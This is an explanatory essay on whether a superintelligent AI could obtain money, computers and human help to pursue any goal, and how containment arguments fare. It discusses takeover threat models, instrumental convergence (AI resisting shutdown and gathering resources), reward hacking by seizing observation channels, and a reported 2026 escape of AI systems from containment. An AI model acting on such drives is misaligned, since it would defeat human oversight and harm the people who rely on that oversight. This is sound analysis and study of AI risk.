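# Whether an AI system that outthinks humans could gain the means to act on any goal, and the arguments about containing it

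## What is being claimed, and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all kinds of thinking. Mathematicians and philosophers have speculated about such machines since the mid-twentieth century. The subject drew much wider attention in 2026, after AI systems built by OpenAI escaped the closed environments meant to hold them and attacked outside computers. Much of the worry rests on the claim that a superintelligence could, through thinking alone, gain the means to act on any goal.

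The claim is that a superintelligence could obtain money, more computers, machines or human help that nobody meant it to have, even if it started with only computers to run on, a task and a way to exchange text with a few people. A good enough planner, persuader, programmer or inventor can get all such resources, and the system could use them to pursue almost any goal, including one its developers opposed. Having no body would not hold it back much, according to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Software can reach the physical world through many channels, and a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

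### Four questions

The central point of this claim is that an AI system that outthinks humans could gain the means it lacks. "It is decades away", "a computer has no lust for power" and "we could always switch it off" sound like replies to the claim, but they don't address that point. People who trade these replies are answering four different questions.

The claim is conditional, so it does not depend on whether such a system will ever exist. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still accept that it would be hard to confine if it did exist. Expectations about when it might arrive have changed a good deal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allowed for anything from ten years to a hundred. In a later statement, *The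 Problem*, MIRI's researchers say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades off.

The second question is whether the system could gain means that nobody gave it. Soares and Fallenstein offer a small example. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This shows that even a blind search can find resources its designers overlooked. It is weak evidence for anything stronger, because nobody was trying to keep the algorithm from using the tracks, while the claim about superintelligence includes means that people are actively trying to withhold.

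A separate question is whether the system would want to gain such means. The word "want" is convenient but misleading, because a system can pursue a goal without having feelings about it. MIRI's researchers count a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays relentlessly to win but has no feelings about winning. The usual reason for expecting a superintelligence to seek more means is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and continued operation, help with almost any goal. Soares and Fallenstein base their case on the usefulness of resources, and see no reason to expect a machine to share drives that evolution gave to humans, such as lust for power.

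The last question is whether people could stop it, either by closing off its options beforehand or by noticing trouble and reacting in time.

MIRI's researchers argue separately that a system with the wrong goals would be motivated to harm people and that it would be able to, because one claim could be true without the other. Stockfish, a chess program, pursues its goal without pause but can do nothing outside a chessboard. The four questions also don't cover the whole subject. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result.

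The second and fourth questions are the hardest to keep apart. A system that could not gain any means would hardly need stopping, and every scheme for holding a system back is meant to keep it from gaining means in a particular setting. The questions are still separate, because a system might be able to gain means but act too slowly or conspicuously to avoid being stopped.

### Intelligence, means and power

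A country might have a brilliant prisoner, a head of state of average ability, and a clerk in the finance ministry who knows where every payment goes.

Intelligence is skill at thinking, which includes learning, working things out and choosing plans that would succeed. The prisoner has the most of it. Knowledge is the true information someone already holds. The clerk has the most of that, and will predict what the ministry will pay out tomorrow more accurately than a genius who has seen no papers for a year.

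Means are whatever lets an agent change the world, such as money, computers, machines, people who act for it, or credentials (the passwords and keys that prove its identity to a computer). A head of state, for example, has a treasury, an army and thousands of officials. Power is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, even when others oppose them. A head of state can raise a tax that people detest, and does not need to be clever to do it.

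Access is narrower and more temporary. It consists of the information, computing resources, channels and permissions that someone can use at a given moment. The clerk can open the payment records this morning but will lose that access if the ministry cancels the clerk's badge at noon, even though the clerk's intelligence and knowledge will be unchanged. The prisoner's access is limited to some letters and a visiting hour.

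The claim is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could use even limited contact with people to gain vast resources, much as a prisoner might try to do through letters and visits. One objection is that many brilliant people have served out their prison sentences. Supporters of the claim reply that the gap in intelligence between the smartest human and a superintelligence would be far greater than the gap between any prisoner and any guard. The two sides disagree about whether a large enough gap would eventually let an AI escape any containment, or whether some barriers would hold however intelligent it was.

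Writers on the subject vary in how they use these words. Bales, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses "power" for the type of thing that helps many agents pursue many objectives, such as money and computing technology, which are means in the vocabulary above. The use of "control" is even less consistent. Soares and Fallenstein use "exerting control" to mean having power over the surroundings, other authors use "control" to mean access, and the phrase "control problem" refers to the whole difficulty of keeping a superintelligence from doing harm.

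Some definitions of superintelligence also assume that the system has power. MIRI's researchers define artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones", and a system that surpasses humanity militarily is powerful by definition. Bostrom's definition, which Soares and Fallenstein quote, requires only that the system be smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Under that definition, one still has to argue that the system could use its intelligence to gain power.

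A subtler version of the same difficulty appears in a mathematical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, and which Soares and Fallenstein discuss. For an agent π it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, is used to give simpler environments more weight. On this measure, intelligence is average success at collecting reward across these environments. A more intelligent agent won't necessarily get its way more often in a given environment, and it may be completely helpless there. The sum includes environments where the agent's actions have no effect, and in those the best and worst agents collect exactly the same reward.

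Soares and Fallenstein criticize the measure for a different reason. The reward depends on what the agent observes, so an agent may score highly by taking control of its own observation channel instead of producing the results the reward was supposed to track.

### Restricting a system and shaping its goals

Containment means limiting what a system can affect, whatever its goals are. Alignment means giving it the goals its developers or users intend, which would make containment unnecessary if it succeeded.

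The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which uses other names for it. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* explains that motivation selection methods influence an AI's goals, and capability control methods restrict what it can do. Capability control corresponds only roughly to containment. It includes boxing, which cuts the system off from the world, but also incentives, which work only because the system has goals, and "stunting", which makes the system itself less able. Definitions of alignment also vary. Soares and Fallenstein reserve "aligned" for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, so a machine that faithfully carried out a thief's intentions would not be aligned in their sense, though it would be under the more common definition.

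Bostrom held that either kind of method would have to be in place before a system became superintelligent. The reason, according to a summary of his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is that the system might afterwards have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could impose anything on it. This reasoning assumes a "yes" to the second question, because if greater intelligence brought little extra power, people could add their safeguards later.

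MIRI's researchers concede that an AI buried deep underground, with no network and no human contact, would do no harm. But it would also be useless, and they observe that companies build AI to affect the world and therefore give it the access it needs. In practice, the systems that matter for containment will be those that people have deliberately given some access to the outside world.

How far a system can reach into the world depends a great deal on whether it acts or only answers. An oracle is a system restricted to answering questions, and a person decides what to do next. An agent carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages.

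In a present-day agent, the underlying model writes a request in an agreed format, naming a tool and specifying what it should do. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses in writing its next request. The same model can therefore serve as an oracle or as an agent, depending on the software around it, and that software is also a natural place for permissions and checks. Using a model only as an oracle offers less protection if a person does whatever it recommends, because that person then carries out the model's instructions as the software would.

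### The claim up to 2014

People were discussing how to stop such a machine before anyone had argued much about how powerful it could become. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Turing thought that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and he mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep them subservient. He argued that people should feel humbled even if this worked. In that passage he did not consider whether a machine might find a way to keep the power on.

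The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the idea that made the subject famous. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it pointless to guess what principles its successors would devise.

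Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Discussions of artificial intelligence rarely leave his argument out, as Gizmodo has noted, but the condition is easy to overlook, and without it his statement becomes a promise. His argument concerns how intelligence might grow. He assumed that somebody would build what the machine designs, so the argument is of little help in explaining how a system would obtain means that people refused to give it.

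That part came later, through a comparison with humans. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its ingenious brains, not to muscles or teeth, and called brain power arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took up the theme in 2012, and Soares and Fallenstein cite them in MIRI's 2014 agenda when they argue that a superintelligent system would likely be able to develop its own tools and strategies for controlling its environment, just as human intelligence allowed people to do.

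The agenda covers this in one sentence, then turns to alignment, its main subject. The sentence is a fairly loose analogy, since the humans who developed those tools were many, had hands, and took thousands of years. The early literature also comes from a small group of people. Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015 and Soares succeeded him, so agreement between the 2012 paper, the 2014 agenda and MIRI's later statements should not count as several independent judgements.

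Bostrom's 2014 book turned the analogy into an extended argument. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, the central inference is that humans succeeded because slightly greater mental faculties let them pass on culture better than other species, so substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power. Bostrom also listed the "superpowers" that would matter most to a system trying to take control, including strategic planning, social manipulation and improving its own intelligence. Readers soon questioned the inference from intelligence to power. One participant in the group asked why human success should be credited to general intelligence, when the advantage might lie in storing and communicating information. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence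 must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

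## The argument from better thinking to broad power

Davis's doubt, that more intelligence might not bring correspondingly more power, applies to part of a longer chain of reasoning. Bostrom and MIRI's researchers rely on the whole chain, which comes to this:

1. Humans dominate other species because of how they think.
2. A superintelligence would exceed humans in those same abilities.
3. Such abilities let whoever has them make or acquire means that nobody gave them.
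4. The same means serve almost any goal.

Therefore, a superintelligence could equip itself for almost any goal.

The conclusion is only about what the system could do, so someone can accept it and still believe that a well-designed system would not take other people's money.

Shorter versions of the argument tend to hide the difficult step. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a teaching handout on Bostrom's book, covers power in a single premise, that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resource on Earth. This premise assumes that the system already has the physical means, which the argument is supposed to show it could get.

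### Whether thinking explains human dominance

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide to do with the forests. Bostrom attributes this contrast to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity, and he starts from it when he argues from human success to the power of a superintelligence.

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, pointed out that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no such power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to humans as humans compare to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it compared more as elephants do to mice. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, but elephants don't control the lives of mice.

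If Davis is right, power does not rise in step with brain size. Most of the growth in brains produced little, and then a modest addition produced farming and cities. One explanation is that a species crosses a threshold when it gains some ability, perhaps language, that makes a huge difference. We can't tell from a single case whether there are more thresholds above the human level.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI's 2015 reply, argues that Bostrom never claimed a superintelligence would be all-powerful, and that it would not need to be, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite important limits on human power. It adds that Bostrom's routes to superintelligence have little in common with the differences between mammal brains, so there is no special reason to expect the gap between AI and humans to resemble the gap between elephants and mice. This is a reasonable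 answer to Davis, but it weakens premise 1, because if comparing elephants with mice is a poor guide to machines, so is comparing humans with chimpanzees.

The remaining advantages come from the hardware itself, especially its speed. MIRI imagines AI scientists whose only advantage is that they think a million times faster than people. They could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, and 250,000 years of it in three months. Davis had argued that running faster only saves time, because if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do anything B can in ten times the time. This is true, but in a contest the slower side doesn't have that extra time. The more serious problem with MIRI's figures is that they measure years of thinking, and MIRI concedes in a footnote that a discovery requiring a new particle accelerator might have to wait for the accelerator.

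MIRI also compares the fast AI to a person sent a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, who could conceivably become dominant there. But the traveller arrives with the technology, so the comparison assumes the means that the AI would have to obtain.

Another objection to premise 1 is that accumulated culture, rather than individual intelligence, made humans powerful. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 8*, one reader argued that the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with modern technology. Human intelligence did not change nearly enough to explain the difference, but the stock of language, writing, tools and specialised knowledge grew far beyond what any one brain could hold. On this view, human intelligence only had to be good enough for knowledge to build up over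 generations.

Another reader replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. That suggests individual human minds had some early advantage, although the people who settled cold regions relied on clothing, fire and stone tools, which they had mostly learned to make from one another. Researchers disagree about what made this accumulation of knowledge possible. A third reader listed the main candidates as the use of symbols (Terrence Deacon's view), the ability to process nested structures (Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker), and the ability to share goals and intentions (Michael Tomasello).

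The strength of the cultural objection depends on which parts of culture made humans dominant. A machine could hold far more of the written record than any person, and Bostrom lists easy copying and memory sharing among the advantages of software, so whatever one copy learned might be available to the others immediately. But culture also includes workshops, markets, laws and millions of people who do what others expect of them, and a system would not gain these by absorbing every book. Human dominance is the achievement of a large, cooperating and well-equipped population, so it is weak evidence about what a single mind could do by exchanging text with a few people.

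### How much room there is above human level

A superintelligence exceeds the best humans by definition, but it could be far better than any human at proving theorems and only slightly better at earning money or winning allies. Premise 2 therefore matters only if the abilities that help a system gain the means to act can go well beyond human level.

MIRI's researchers argue that human brains are nowhere near any general limit on intelligence. Evolution could not enlarge them freely, because bigger heads need a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. Engineers, however, can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The researchers also cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that trained from scratch, without any human games, and surpassed every human player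 at the board game Go in three days.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a simpler argument from the differences between people. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Each winner shows that the loser was not at the limit of what is possible, and the paper argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the best human so far were exactly at that limit.

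Davis objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. Bostrom wrote differential equations for it, and Davis thought that Bostrom's expectation of rapid progress beyond human level depended on this simplification. MIRI replied that the equations were only illustrations and that the reasoning works just as well with a list of separate abilities. Bostrom also doubted that a single score would be useful. He wrote that if someone could establish that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do.

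Some people doubt that intelligence can be measured. In reply, the AI Futures Project cites a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, not entirely serious, that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size also has many dimensions, and it's hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. This answers the objection that superintelligence is meaningless, but not the question of how far useful abilities can exceed human level.

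Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that AI can improve, but not far beyond people, at many real-world tasks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that chess is unusual, and that people doing many other tasks are already close to the "irreducible error", which remains because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI system would have little room to surpass humans at two abilities it would badly need to gain the means to act on its goals.

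The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible and that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most skills. But it notes that the best forecasting has kept improving since the 1980s, and that at each stage someone could have mistaken the current best for the limit. In a guide to their essay, posted on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never treated human performance as fixed. They say that better polls and training improve forecasts, and that people can use AI to improve further. But they argue that forecasting, unlike chess, gives little advantage to whoever can do the most computation.

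*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample, since speed was not the obstacle there either. Human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The reply also describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. The protein example shows that people can mistake the limit of their own ability for the limit of what is possible. It doesn't show that they have made this mistake about elections, because an election, unlike a protein's shape, depends on what millions of people do next. How far AI can surpass humans has to be established separately for each ability, and premise 2 is strongest for technical work and weakest where success depends on other people's choices.

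### Turning ability into means

The system must at some point obtain money, computers to run on, or a person willing to act for it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), gives some of the usual examples. A superintelligent system might profit from the stock market, run sophisticated misinformation campaigns or develop new military technology.

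They suggest "supercapability" as a better term than "superintelligence", because such arguments only need a system to be very good at tasks useful for gaining power. This avoids disputes about what intelligence is, but it comes close to assuming premise 3. If a supercapable system is by definition good at gaining power, the hard question becomes whether better thinking would make a system supercapable. MIRI acknowledged a similar problem in its reply to Davis. It said the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power is trivial if "intelligence" is just a name for a kind of power.

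Narayanan and Kapoor reject the step from intelligence to power. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and that humans have gained it through technology. In their guide, they say that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, and not because of human biology. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a system that needs a bank to approve a transfer would still need that approval after making itself more intelligent.

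*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people developed technology by being intelligent. That is true, but it only shows that intelligence is necessary. Inventors also needed metals, workshops, customers and earlier inventions, and the question is whether an AI system could get the equivalents from owners who don't want to provide them.

The same essay responds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people in the world are not the most intelligent. It answers that powerful people get as much intelligence as they can by hiring physicists, and that an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs. But presidents can hire physicists because they already control treasuries, so this example fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well as the opposing one.

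Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they deny that AI can usefully be called more intelligent than people who have its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people it helps. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but by around 2013 the human partner had become useless. The comparison also assumes that the AI is helping. If a superintelligence were working against people, they would need help from another AI that was capable enough and trustworthy.

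The two sides also disagree about whether a superintelligence could overcome external limits. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies that have built a superintelligence to use it to get past obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor treat institutions as barriers that more capable software doesn't remove. Both could be right about different barriers. A skilled persuader may get an official to sign a form, but persuasion can't make a power station produce twice its maximum output. Premise 3 is more plausible the more of the relevant barriers are people's decisions.

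The argument also depends on how strong premise 3 is. A modest version, such as that a superb programmer with an internet connection could earn some money, is hard to deny. Davis was attacking a much stronger claim, that a superintelligence could easily outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI says that Bostrom never claimed this, and the argument doesn't need him to, since people who haven't noticed a threat don't unite against it. But "almost any goal" includes goals that many people would resist strongly, so the system would need enough means to succeed despite some organised opposition, and the modest version of premise 3 doesn't establish that it could get them.

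### Why the same means serve almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same means can serve very different goals. Money, for example, is useful both to someone who wants to cure malaria and to someone who wants to corner the market in tin. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable autonomous systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources. He called these and a few other tendencies the "basic AI drives". A system built only to maximise the number of paperclips would resist destruction because it would predict that fewer paperclips would be made without it. In 2012 Bostrom refined the idea into the thesis that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate goals.

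Premise 4 requires only that resources are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom defended the stronger claim that advanced systems would therefore tend to pursue resources. Bales and colleagues illustrate the weaker claim with a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing. Whether it would try to get the money depends on how it makes decisions and what other goals it has.

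Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, gave the stronger claim a mathematical form. In their model the universe consists of n regions, and region i is in some state sᵢ. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. "Resources" can mean energy or matter, but also technology, which the model represents as something the agent must have before it can take certain actions. The value of the final outcome is a sum over the regions:

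U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ)

The agent considers every sequence of actions its resources permit and chooses one whose final state has the highest value. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that nothing that happens there affects the total. If people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, the question is whether it would leave that region alone.

The model gives little support for that hope. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and eventually produces new ones. They have in mind something like solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate more than they took. Suppose the agent plans to make paperclips in one region and leave another untouched, and could build panels in the second region using only resources the plan leaves idle. Building the panels can't make the outcome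 worse by the agent's values, because the paperclip plan goes ahead as before and the agent doesn't care what happens to the second region. If the extra energy would allow more paperclips, building the panels and using the energy is a better plan. Extra resources are never detrimental in the model, so the agent takes them unless its own values count against doing so.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude that such an agent would trade and cooperate only while doing so gained it more than taking resources by force or other means. This challenges the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. The resources in the human region would still have value to the agent, even if there were plenty elsewhere.

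The proof depends on strong simplifications, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly acknowledge. Each region changes only according to its own state and the agent's actions there, and regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The people in the second region therefore can't respond to the solar panels by sabotaging the paperclip factory in the first. In reality, acquiring resources can attract attention and provoke resistance, so a cautious agent has good reason to leave some of them alone. The model also describes what a powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it", as Benson-Tilsen and Soares put it. It therefore supports a claim about motivation but doesn't bear on premise 3.

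### Philosophical objections to instrumental convergence

Several philosophers have questioned particular items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. According to Bales and colleagues, Gallow examined the proposed intermediate goals separately and concluded that some are plausibly convergent and others are not. Salib disputed the inclusion of self-improvement, arguing that an AI might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so might see the improvement as a risk. Even resources are not useful for every goal, since they don't help an agent whose goal is to do nothing.

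Goertzel objected more broadly that what matters for safety is the goals future systems actually have, which will depend on developers' intentions, training methods and technical limits. An intermediate goal that is useful for most possible goals might still be useless for the few that real systems are likely to have. Bales and colleagues find this persuasive and say it also applies to the critics, because Gallow's negative results assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. They recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals real systems are likely to have.

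Other objections concern whether dangerous goals would arise at all. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it could reflect on its own goals, and that an AI able to do so might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues answer that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Eric Drexler argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues also cite David Thorstad, a more general sceptic, among those who question whether the risk is large enough to deserve even the attention due to a small chance of catastrophe.

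Most of these objections don't refute premise 4, because they concern whether a superintelligence would seek resources, while the conclusion is only that it could obtain them. Even if Salib is right that an AI would choose not to improve itself, the abilities it would have gained are no less useful. Goertzel's objection applies more directly, because he warns against worrying about "almost any goal" when real systems may have only a narrow range of goals. But money and computers are so versatile that it's difficult to name an ambitious real-world goal they would not help with.

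### Many copies at human level

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems might gain great power without being superintelligent. Software is cheap and easy to copy, so the number of capable AIs could grow quickly. If they cooperated, they might be able to seize substantial power through numbers alone, an idea Bales and colleagues call "supernumerosity".

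This largely avoids the question of how far AI can exceed human level. It also turns the cultural objection to premise 1 into support. If humans became powerful by cooperating in large numbers and building on one another's knowledge, a large population of AIs that shared what they learned could become powerful the same way, much faster.

Karnofsky's argument depends, however, on the copies cooperating much better than people do, since numbers alone are not enough. The world already has about eight billion human-level minds, and they don't act as one. Cooperation may be easier for copies that start with the same goal, but a goal such as "earn money for my user" could set them against each other when their users are competitors.

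Copying a model's file is easy, but running a million copies of a demanding model takes many computers, which are themselves means. A company that already runs a million copies for its customers has supplied those means. If the company runs only one copy, the system has to obtain the computers before it can run the others, so premise 3 is as hard to satisfy as before.

### Which premises carry the most weight

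The argument depends most on premise 3, because better thinking and more copies would matter little if the system could not obtain anything its owners wanted to keep from it. Neither the history of human evolution nor the formal model shows that it could. Critics can reject the comparison with other species without refuting the conclusion, since that comparison is only evidence that thinking leads to power, and a proponent could look for evidence elsewhere. Premise 4 is secure as long as it claims only that resources are useful.

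Premise 2 comes next, because a system would need a large advantage in the particular abilities needed to obtain means, and the evidence for such an advantage is much stronger for technical work than for dealing with people. A convincing case for the conclusion would have to name those abilities, the barriers they would overcome and the means they would provide.

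## What thinking alone cannot supply

Better thinking would not remove some of the barriers between a superintelligence and the means to act. A chemist waiting for a reaction to finish, for example, gains nothing from being cleverer during the wait. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to look for such barriers. Economists ask how much an extra unit of labour or capital would add to output, and the answer depends on what else is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

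Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things could still hold them back: the outside world limits how fast they can act, the data they need may not exist, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people and laws block many shortcuts, and physical laws set absolute limits. He finds it implausible that the extra intelligence would achieve little, and equally implausible that it would transform the world within days.

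Physical laws matter least here, because actions like stealing a password don't come close to any physical limit. The other four could each stop a system from gaining the means to act, though some are much easier to get around than others.

### Facts that only experiment can settle

*That Alien Message*, a short story by Yudkowsky (2008), is the boldest account of what thinking can do with little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and stop after about four million bits. Scientists study the pattern for ten years and are left with two main theories. One is that the pattern is a picture of a space with different physics from ours. A second pattern then arrives and fits that theory but not the other. The scientists revise their equations after the third pattern, and by the fifth they can predict the next one almost exactly.

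Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence of his senses. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit is very high, because twenty ideal bits could pick out one possibility from a million equally likely ones.

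Real data are rarely ideal. A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most frames of a video repeat earlier ones, and that the crucial facts may not be in any of them. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. The video alone would give a viewer no sign that masses attract each other, and the viewer could explain the fall just as well by supposing the camera was on an accelerating spaceship. To measure this attraction in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

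Yudkowsky has a partial defence, which a commenter on the essay develops. He said only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, perhaps below Newton's theory, and it seems possible that a mind with a much better grasp of mathematics would find the two theories about equally simple. But a system with the right theory somewhere on a long list still needs observations that would come out differently under each theory to find out which one to rely on.

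In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, uses Archimedes to argue that genius cannot replace missing knowledge. Archimedes worked out the law of the lever and anticipated integral calculus, so he was presumably about as gifted as Einstein. Luuk argues that Archimedes still could not have produced the theory of relativity, because he had no algebraic notation, no long record of planetary observations, and no results from the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. Luuk thinks a superintelligence would be limited in the same way, and could not have determined the structure of DNA from what people knew before X-ray crystallography.

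The Archimedes example treats two kinds of missing knowledge, mathematical and experimental, as one. Luuk also asks why Archimedes did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the proof required centuries of further mathematics and no experiments. A fast enough thinker might do that mathematics for itself. Luuk grants elsewhere that mathematics is an exception, but notes that searching for proofs takes time and that a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone builds something with it. The relativity example is stronger, because Archimedes could not have worked out the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment by reasoning alone.

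A present-day AI system also starts with far more than Archimedes had, and people have probably not drawn every useful conclusion from what they have already published. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, though nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but, on his definition of knowledge, did not know existed until they detected it in 2012. But an agent can often act without knowledge in this strict sense, as a burglar does when he tries a safe combination he is only fairly sure of.

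The end of Yudkowsky's story puts him closer to Luuk than the falling apple suggests. The humans discover that they are living in a simulation run by aliens who are not very bright, and they plan their escape. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, send orders to laboratories that make the equivalent of proteins, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials. The humans think far better than the aliens, but they still depend on them for experimental results, equipment and physical labour.

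### Systems too chaotic to predict

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails even for someone who knows the rules perfectly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to question the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people at nearly everything. Heninger and Johnson assume the superintelligence has unlimited computing power and is constrained only by the laws of physics. Their research group, AI Impacts, also published a worked example.

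The example, by Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, has a ball bouncing between three round disks, each of radius R, with gaps of at least L between them. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it hits a slightly different part of the curved edge and leaves at a different angle, and the error widens as the ball crosses to the next disk. If the initial uncertainty in the ball's position is d₀, then after N bounces it is at least

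d_N ≥ (2L/R)^N · d₀

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Heninger argues that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, however intelligent they are.

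The formula also shows that greater precision would help little. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it by the fourth bounce. Atomic precision, which is a million times better, would add only eight more bounces.

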